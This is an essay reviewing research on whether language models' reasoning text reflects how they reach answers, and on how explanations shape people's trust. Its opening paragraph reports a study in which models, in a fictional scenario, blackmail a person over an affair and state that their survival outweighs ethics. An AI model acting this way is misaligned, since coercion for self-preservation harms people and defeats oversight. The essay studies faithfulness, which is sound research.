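When a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning, the model can write the same content again later. *Thought Branches* therefore restarted the model until the content stayed out of the whole text, then checked whether the model's decision had changed. One test used a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone by threatening to reveal an affair. The models' reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Most readers would take this as the reason for the blackmail, and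 in Malle's terms it would be a desire or a valuing. But these statements were the easiest to keep out, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect.

This result supports Levy and colleagues' main point with a better test. How relevant a sentence looks is a poor guide to how much it affected the answer, and a stated motive may be one of the least important parts of the text. Readers may still be able to learn something from reasoning text about how a model reached its answer.

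Training people to read the text more carefully may not show them what led to the answer, because careful readers can agree on how the steps of an argument relate without having found out how the model produced it. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) drew up a detailed scheme for marking which steps in a reasoning text follow from, check or contradict which others. Four of the researchers applied it to 31 texts and agreed closely (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Language models then marked up 1,260 more. For one model's solutions to competition maths problems, the researchers compared these links with the effects of making the model ignore a step, as Bogdan and colleagues had done. The measured effects predicted the links hardly better than assuming that each step was connected to the steps nearest to it.

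### Should we call it thought?

In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should treat a model's reasoning text as a record of thinking. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the text before them contains. This favours text that helps the model reach the answer, even if that text is false or makes no sense to a reader. Because the models learned from human writing, they produce phrases like "hmm" and "wait a minute". People who skim pages of this text see familiar phrases and assume that the rest is sound.

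In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers trained some models on mazes paired with the step-by-step record of a standard search program solving them. They trained others on mazes paired with records from different mazes, so the steps did not describe the solution. These models found paths about as well as those trained on the correct records, or better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed the two kinds. The length of a record also didn't indicate how much effort a problem required. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long records for an empty grid, where a path is trivial to find.

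In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar experiment with small language models and ordinary questions, and found that training on correct reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. On questions about overlapping dates, one model got 64% right after training on correct answers with wrong reasoning, but 53% when the reasoning was also correct. On questions from a search engine, training on correct reasoning led to higher accuracy (26% against 20%).

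They also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning text, with 25 people reading each kind. DeepSeek-R1's long texts were the best training material for all but one of the models, but people found them the hardest to follow. Readers rated on a five-point scale whether the text helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. They gave DeepSeek's texts 3.3, summaries of those texts 4.5, and short texts built by fixed rules 4.9. A score of 3.3 is still above the middle of the scale, so DeepSeek's texts were tiring but readable. The ratings measure only how plausible a text is and can't show whether it is faithful.

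In *State over Tokens*, a follow-up to the deletion study, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe how a model can need text that doesn't explain what the model does. They imagine a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard, and who can add only one word each time. The person would write down what they needed to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the work done in their head.

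Their mathematical example is the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The list contains every number the program needs to get 42, but not the rule for combining them. The program could also add 10 to each number when writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back, and an observer would then misread every number. This shows that a model could use words in a private sense, but not that any model does.

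The dispute is sharpest over the word "aha", which DeepSeek's developers presented as a moment of insight when it appeared in R1's reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" marks a sudden change of mental state, whereas the model carries no such state from one token to the next, and the only change is that its text now includes "aha". That conclusion seems hasty, because the model processes the whole text again before each token, and something in that processing made "aha" likely at this point and not earlier. The model may have detected a mistake.

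Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such phrases do carry information. In maths and science problems, 78% of the steps that reasoning models commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66% of those they expressed uncertainty about and 46% of those they rejected. A user who sees "but I'm not sure" therefore has some reason to check the step before it. (A language model judged which steps were correct.)

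They also found that 80% of the errors in reasoning models' texts had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. But these links are the ones a careful reader would draw, and they found that such links don't match the measured effects. An error that looks abandoned may still have influenced what came later.

### What the text still gives away

The best evidence that reasoning text is informative comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Much like the whiteboard comparison, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the text as a tool the model uses rather than as the model's story about itself. But it concludes, more hopefully, that if a model can't do a task without writing down the steps, the steps have to be in the text.

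METR gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues had to be worked out, such as one that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its steps. METR found only three of these runs in which the model might have both hidden those steps and failed to mention the clue.

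METR used a more lenient standard than the cue tests described earlier. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. The model made up the dream, but its text still shows how it got 23, so METR counted such cases as faithful enough.

METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the first model had used one. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those without. It did almost as well when the clue was so simple that the first model didn't need to write out any reasoning to use it.

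These results are compatible with Levy and colleagues' because the readers had different tasks. METR's reader had to judge from the whole text whether a model had solved a problem or copied the answer, while Levy's readers had to find one sentence that changed another. METR's task is closer to what users want to know, for example whether the chatbot worked out a mortgage payment or took it from the document they pasted. But METR's reader was a language model with carefully tested instructions, and ordinary users might do worse. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often. METR's condition will hold for fewer tasks if models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

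Kambhampati and colleagues' experiments show that a model's reasoning text need not mean what it seems to mean, though METR's show that in large models it often does when the task is hard enough. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be readable as reasoning, but think users can't rely on this when deciding whether to trust an answer. The evidence supports them on that narrower point. Nothing in the text marks which passages to believe, and the blackmail study shows how easily a reader could pick the wrong one.

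### Watching a chatbot "think"

Most users don't see the raw reasoning text. Kambhampati and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide it and show a tidier summary. Levy's participants read the full text of open models, so the results don't directly apply to these summaries. Bhambri's ratings suggest that summaries are easier to read, but a summary can leave out the remark that changed the answer.

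In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied how such displays affect people's impressions. They had 234 US adults tell a chatbot about a bad habit and a situation that had upset them. For two-thirds of them, a panel showed the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before its advice appeared. The panel contained a sentence or two about the chatbot's aims, stressing either emotional support or expert knowledge. The researchers generated the advice with the same prompt in every group, so the displayed thinking had no part in producing it.

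Participants nevertheless treated it as part of the process. One felt that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". Another, who had seen the expert version, said "It affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The emotional version raised ratings of the chatbot's warmth from 4.0 out of 7 with no display to 4.7. The expert version raised scores for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Neither version reliably changed how competent people found the chatbot. Cox and colleagues' summary still describes the expert version as seeming competent, as some participants did in their comments.

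The effect on trust is less clear than the score suggests. Only one of the score's four questions was about trust, and the others were about whether the chatbot had understood the participant's goals, needs and intentions. The group that saw no thinking also had no five-second display, and some people may have liked the pause itself. Several others disliked the display, calling it "patronizing" or "inauthentic", and the wait irritated one. The study also didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice.

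People who try to use the text to check an answer run into other problems. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants looked for errors in the initial plan, some in the key results, and some in the places where the model repeated itself. Many found the text too long and lost track when the model corrected itself or branched off. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), users could edit a model's reasoning as a diagram. One participant had always wanted to do this, while others saw no need to read the steps. Most said they would want to double-check the reasoning when asking for advice about their own lives.

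Several participants in *When the Chain Breaks* ended up searching the web or comparing the steps with what they already knew. These checks can show whether a step is true, but not why the model gave its answer.

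## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A model's reasoning text may help people decide whether its answer is right, even though they usually can't see from the text what led to that answer. An explanation of a wrong answer might contain a mistake that a reader can spot, but it might also be as convincing as an explanation of a right one.

### Accepting more answers, or better ones

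An explanation can make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and it can make them better at telling the two apart. To separate these effects, researchers need to measure the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. The first share minus the second measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepts or rejects every answer scores zero.

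Suppose a chatbot gives a user 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Without explanations, she accepts 30 of the right answers (60%) and 25 of the wrong ones (50%), a difference of 10 points. With explanations, she accepts 40 of the right answers (80%) and 35 of the wrong ones (70%), so the difference is still 10 points. If the explanations instead led her to accept 35 right answers (70%) and 20 wrong ones (40%), the difference would rise to 30 points, even though she would accept 55 answers in total, the same number as without explanations.

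Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also measure false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For this user it is 45% without explanations (25 of 55), 47% in the first case with explanations and 36% in the second. False trust depends on the model as well as on the user. If the model is right with probability p, and people accept a share R of its right answers and a share W of its wrong ones, then

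false trust = (1 − p)W / (pR + (1 − p)W).

### Hard exam problems

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, since anyone who can solve it doesn't need the explanation. They recruited high-school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each participant saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

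One group saw only DeepSeek-R1's answers. Another also saw its full reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of that text. The remaining groups saw explanations written by a separate model, which was given each problem and R1's answer. For one-sided explanations, the model had to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For two-sided explanations, it had to give reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

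| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

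Palod and colleagues' figures show that people distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well with two-sided arguments and with the full reasoning text, although the abstract concludes that only two-sided arguments helped. People who read the full text accepted more answers overall. Compared with seeing only the answer, two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 7. The full text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. Two-sided arguments would therefore suit a user who has more to lose from accepting a wrong answer than from rejecting a right one, and the full text would suit a user in the opposite position.

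In Palod and colleagues' figures, both the two-sided group and the summary group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the researchers write that only the two-sided group did. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, even though the researchers warn that explanations create it. The full text does so well in their data that it is a little surprising, since all three researchers had signed the position paper against treating reasoning text as thought.

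None of these differences is reliable. Each rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error for comparing two groups' differences is about 19 points. The full text's 15-point lead over the bare answer could be due to chance, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. The study is stronger evidence against the claim that two-sided arguments are uniquely helpful than for any ranking of the five formats.

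The benefit may also depend on what the reader knows. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of the bare answers correctly, compared with 56.7% of those with two-sided arguments and 58.9% of those with the full text. When they said they knew the solution at once, they did best with the bare answer (80.0%) or the summary (79.2%), and two-sided arguments seemed to make their judgments less accurate (61.5%). These subgroups are even smaller, but it makes sense that someone who already knows the answer gains little from reading a case against it.

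It is less obvious how a case against an answer could help someone who can't solve the problem. One of the two-sided texts discusses an integral that R1 got right. Nearly all the objections to its answer are hypothetical, such as that someone who calculated one part as −1 instead of 1 would arrive at a different option. A reader might notice that the objections don't identify an actual mistake and take that as a good sign. For a wrong answer, the model might find a real mistake. Palod and colleagues didn't test whether readers reasoned this way.

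### If the model is usually right

Palod and colleagues chose problems so that half of the answers would be wrong, because an experiment with few wrong answers can hardly measure how people respond to them. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are much easier for a model than these problems. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and people who see its full reasoning text accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

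A low rate of false trust can simply mean that the model seldom makes mistakes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right, and people accept about 713 of those and 27 of the 50 wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is then 27 out of about 740, or 3.7%, compared with 41.9% in the experiment. The rate is lower even though people are no better at judging answers and still accept over half of the wrong ones.

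Their judgement doesn't help much here either. Someone who accepted all 1,000 answers would have a false trust of 5%. People who read the text and judge each answer lower this to 3.7%, but they reject about 238 right answers to catch 23 wrong ones. That could be worthwhile if checking a rejected answer takes only a quick search and an error means the wrong dose of a medicine, but for pub-quiz questions they would do better to accept every answer.

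In practice the rates would probably change, because people who learned that a model was nearly always right would presumably accept more of its answers, including more of the wrong ones. The calculation is also based on errors being equally easy to spot however accurate the model is, but the few errors of a very good model may be the hardest to notice.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

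The reliance experiment by Kim and colleagues had many more participants. In August 2024, they gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with one reply from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, half included an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), and half included links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, and the researchers recorded whether the participant's final answer matched Theta's.

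| What the reply included | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Shown only Theta's answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers already looked more plausible. The important result is how explanations and sources changed this difference.

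In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. They don't report a reliable difference between these increases, so the safest interpretation is that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was reliable. Of the features in this experiment, sources have the strongest evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

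The sources did so even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every link a chatbot provides. Invented references could make a wrong answer more convincing to people who never open them.

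Some participants took missing sources as a sign of error, and one called this "a red flag". But the researchers had removed the links at random, so in this experiment their absence was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Missing sources might be a useful sign in daily life if chatbots tend to lack sources for the things they get wrong.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask further questions, whether the answer was right or wrong. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask Theta, compared with 27.6% when the answer came with an explanation. For right answers, the share fell by about as much, from 71.4% to 28.2%.

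Whether a chatbot should add an explanation to its sources depends on how accurate the chatbot is. When half of its answers are wrong, these rates mean that participants are correct 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same rates would give 71% with sources alone and 77% with both, because the explanations would mostly persuade people of true things. Kim and colleagues likewise note that leaving out the explanation can lower overall accuracy when the model is much more accurate than its users.

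Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at just under half. Such contradictions made participants less likely to accept wrong answers, but they still agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory replies, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones.

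None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so this result doesn't show whether contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The video experiment, where explanations for right answers also contained contradictions, gives some reason to doubt that they help.

### Long explanations and confident ones

If explanations persuade people of wrong answers nearly as well as right ones, readers may be responding to features that have little to do with correctness, such as length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The questions were multiple-choice for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia for a version of GPT-4o.

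Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by the chance that a person gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The researchers also calculated the probability that each model assigned to its answers, and these probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. So the probabilities contained much information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

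In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some replies had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The longer the reply, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with the single sentence (0.57).

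Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes. First, people tend to prefer detailed replies, and developers train models on people's preferences, so models may learn to write more convincingly than their accuracy justifies. Second, once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. Either would make an explanation of a wrong answer look much like an explanation of a right one.

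Explanations also affect how far people follow advice that isn't simply right or wrong. In a study of 472 university students, Rebholz, Koop and Hütter, in *Conversational User Interfaces*, used estimation problems such as how many football pitches it would take to hold everyone in Germany. Students made a first estimate, saw ChatGPT's, and made a final one. Koop (2024) gives the measure on a poster about the study:

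weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a student first estimates 5,000 pitches, ChatGPT's answer is 25,000 and the student settles on 17,000, the weight is the student's shift of 12,000 divided by the initial gap of 20,000, or 0.6. The scale runs from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it completely.

Explanations raised this weight, and so did a button to request more information. However, Rebholz reports in *The Key Role of Interaction with Algorithms in Augmented Judgment and Decision-Making* that explanations had no greater effect on students who asked for them. The weight measures only how far people moved toward the advice, so a student who fully adopts a terrible estimate gets a weight of 1. There was some sign that students could tell good advice from bad, because according to In-Mind they gave less weight to advice when the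 explanation suggested that it might be poor.

### Missing a flaw in the reasoning

Readers would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones if they noticed bad reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice it by planting flaws in a model's reasoning about moral situations. Each of 800 participants saw one situation, described in words and a picture, along with the model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and in the rest the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

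Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported one in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts, so they were only modestly able to spot a missing step. This is understandable, since readers have to work out for themselves what is missing, and some may have thought the step too obvious to state.

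People who missed a flaw treated the reasoning much as if it had been sound. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with the verdict averaged 4.08 and their trust in the system 3.12, compared with 4.21 and 3.23 for sound reasoning. Those who reported the flaw averaged 3.30 and 1.99. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced without any tampering, so readers may most often encounter the kind of flaw they are least likely to notice.

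Park and colleagues found that people who agreed with a verdict tended to check its reasoning less. Their data show only a correlation, so they do not claim that agreement caused people to stop checking. People who notice a flaw may lower their agreement, or people who dislike a verdict may look harder for flaws. Participants also answered the question about errors first, which may have made them more critical than someone just reading a chatbot's reply.

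The researchers also varied the tone, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "clearly" in another. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone had no reliable effect on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the error-report percentages seem to include the sound texts, because they average about 46%, whereas people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed texts. A confident tone may therefore have made people less likely to report errors of any kind, including ones that weren't there, without necessarily making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

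### Remedies

The same distinction applies to remedies. Steyvers and colleagues found that the wording "I'm not sure" strongly lowered people's confidence. If a chatbot opened every reply with it, people would probably accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Bo and colleagues in which several remedies had roughly this result, reducing over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate.

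Expressions of doubt are useful when the answers are in fact doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the participants' judgements of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these judgements, people's estimates of how accurate the answers were came closer to the actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that worked this way.

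Even so, people's own answers to the questions did not improve. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A user who learns that an answer is probably wrong still has three other options and may know nothing about any of them. Outside an experiment, they could look up the answer, so a good warning might help more than this result suggests.

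A model's stated doubt can be as unfaithful as its stated reasons. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they have the same velocity. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to sound unsure, it made up a reason for doubt, saying that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. "I'm not sure" can be informative when the wording follows the model's internal probability, but the reasons that follow may not be.

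Asking the chatbot to review its answer seems to do little. In the small study that preceded their experiment, Kim and colleagues had people revisit the same questions using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". Participants changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, all from wrong to right. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8, mostly about answers they hadn't changed.

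Another remedy is to teach people what kind of thing a language model is. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce this. The video that presented language models as machines helped a little more, making viewers warier of replies that contradicted themselves. General knowledge about models may help people react to a warning sign, but it doesn't enable them to identify which of two equally smooth answers is wrong.

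Removing the explanation does not protect people from being misled either. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), an experiment on health claims, reports that more than half of people moved their judgement towards the AI's when it only labelled a claim true or false. Getting any suggestion often mattered more than the kind of suggestion.

Accurate sources are the best-supported remedy, because they lowered agreement with wrong answers and raised it with right ones in a fairly large experiment. Wording that matches the model's internal probability comes next, though the test was a simulation. Two-sided arguments may work, but they need a study several times larger that compares them with both the full reasoning text and the bare answer.

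### What did readers take the explanations to be?

These experiments measured which answers people accepted, but most did not measure how people thought the model worked. Most therefore cannot show whether someone accepted an explained answer because she thought the model had reasoned its way to it, because the facts in the explanation seemed right, or because a long paragraph looked like the work of someone knowledgeable.

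Kim and colleagues asked about this in their interviews, but they didn't ask the 308 people in the experiment, a separate group, what they thought Theta was doing. A few comments from the experiment give a hint. One participant complained that one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion", which implies that the longer ones did, but we don't know whether the other participants thought so too. Steyvers and colleagues asked only for probabilities, Park and colleagues measured only errors, agreement and trust, and the weight of advice in Rebholz's study is also a measure of behaviour. Puppart and Aru used a text to try to change how students understood the model. Their failure could mean either that the text didn't change the students' understanding or that the change didn't affect what they accepted.

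Palod and colleagues came closest to measuring a construal. After each problem, they asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. This ranking is nearly the reverse of how much each type of text could have shown about how the model reached its answer. R1 produced the full reasoning text on the way to its answer, while the one-sided explanations came from a different model that had no access to R1's reasoning and was instructed to defend whatever answer it received.

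Participants who found the full text helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, while those who didn't accepted 35.6%. Yet participants judged the answers more accurately when they found the text unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%). One reason is that more of those answers were wrong (about 56% against 45%), so a text that was hard to follow was a weak sign of a wrong answer.

But participants rated the text only after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided the answer was right. An experiment could avoid this by asking people what they think the text is before they see any answers, and by truthfully telling half of them that another model wrote it after the answer was produced. If those people accepted fewer answers, this would show that the others had been treating the text as a record of how the answer was reached. If they accepted just as many,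 this would show that the argument itself persuaded people, regardless of who or what wrote it.
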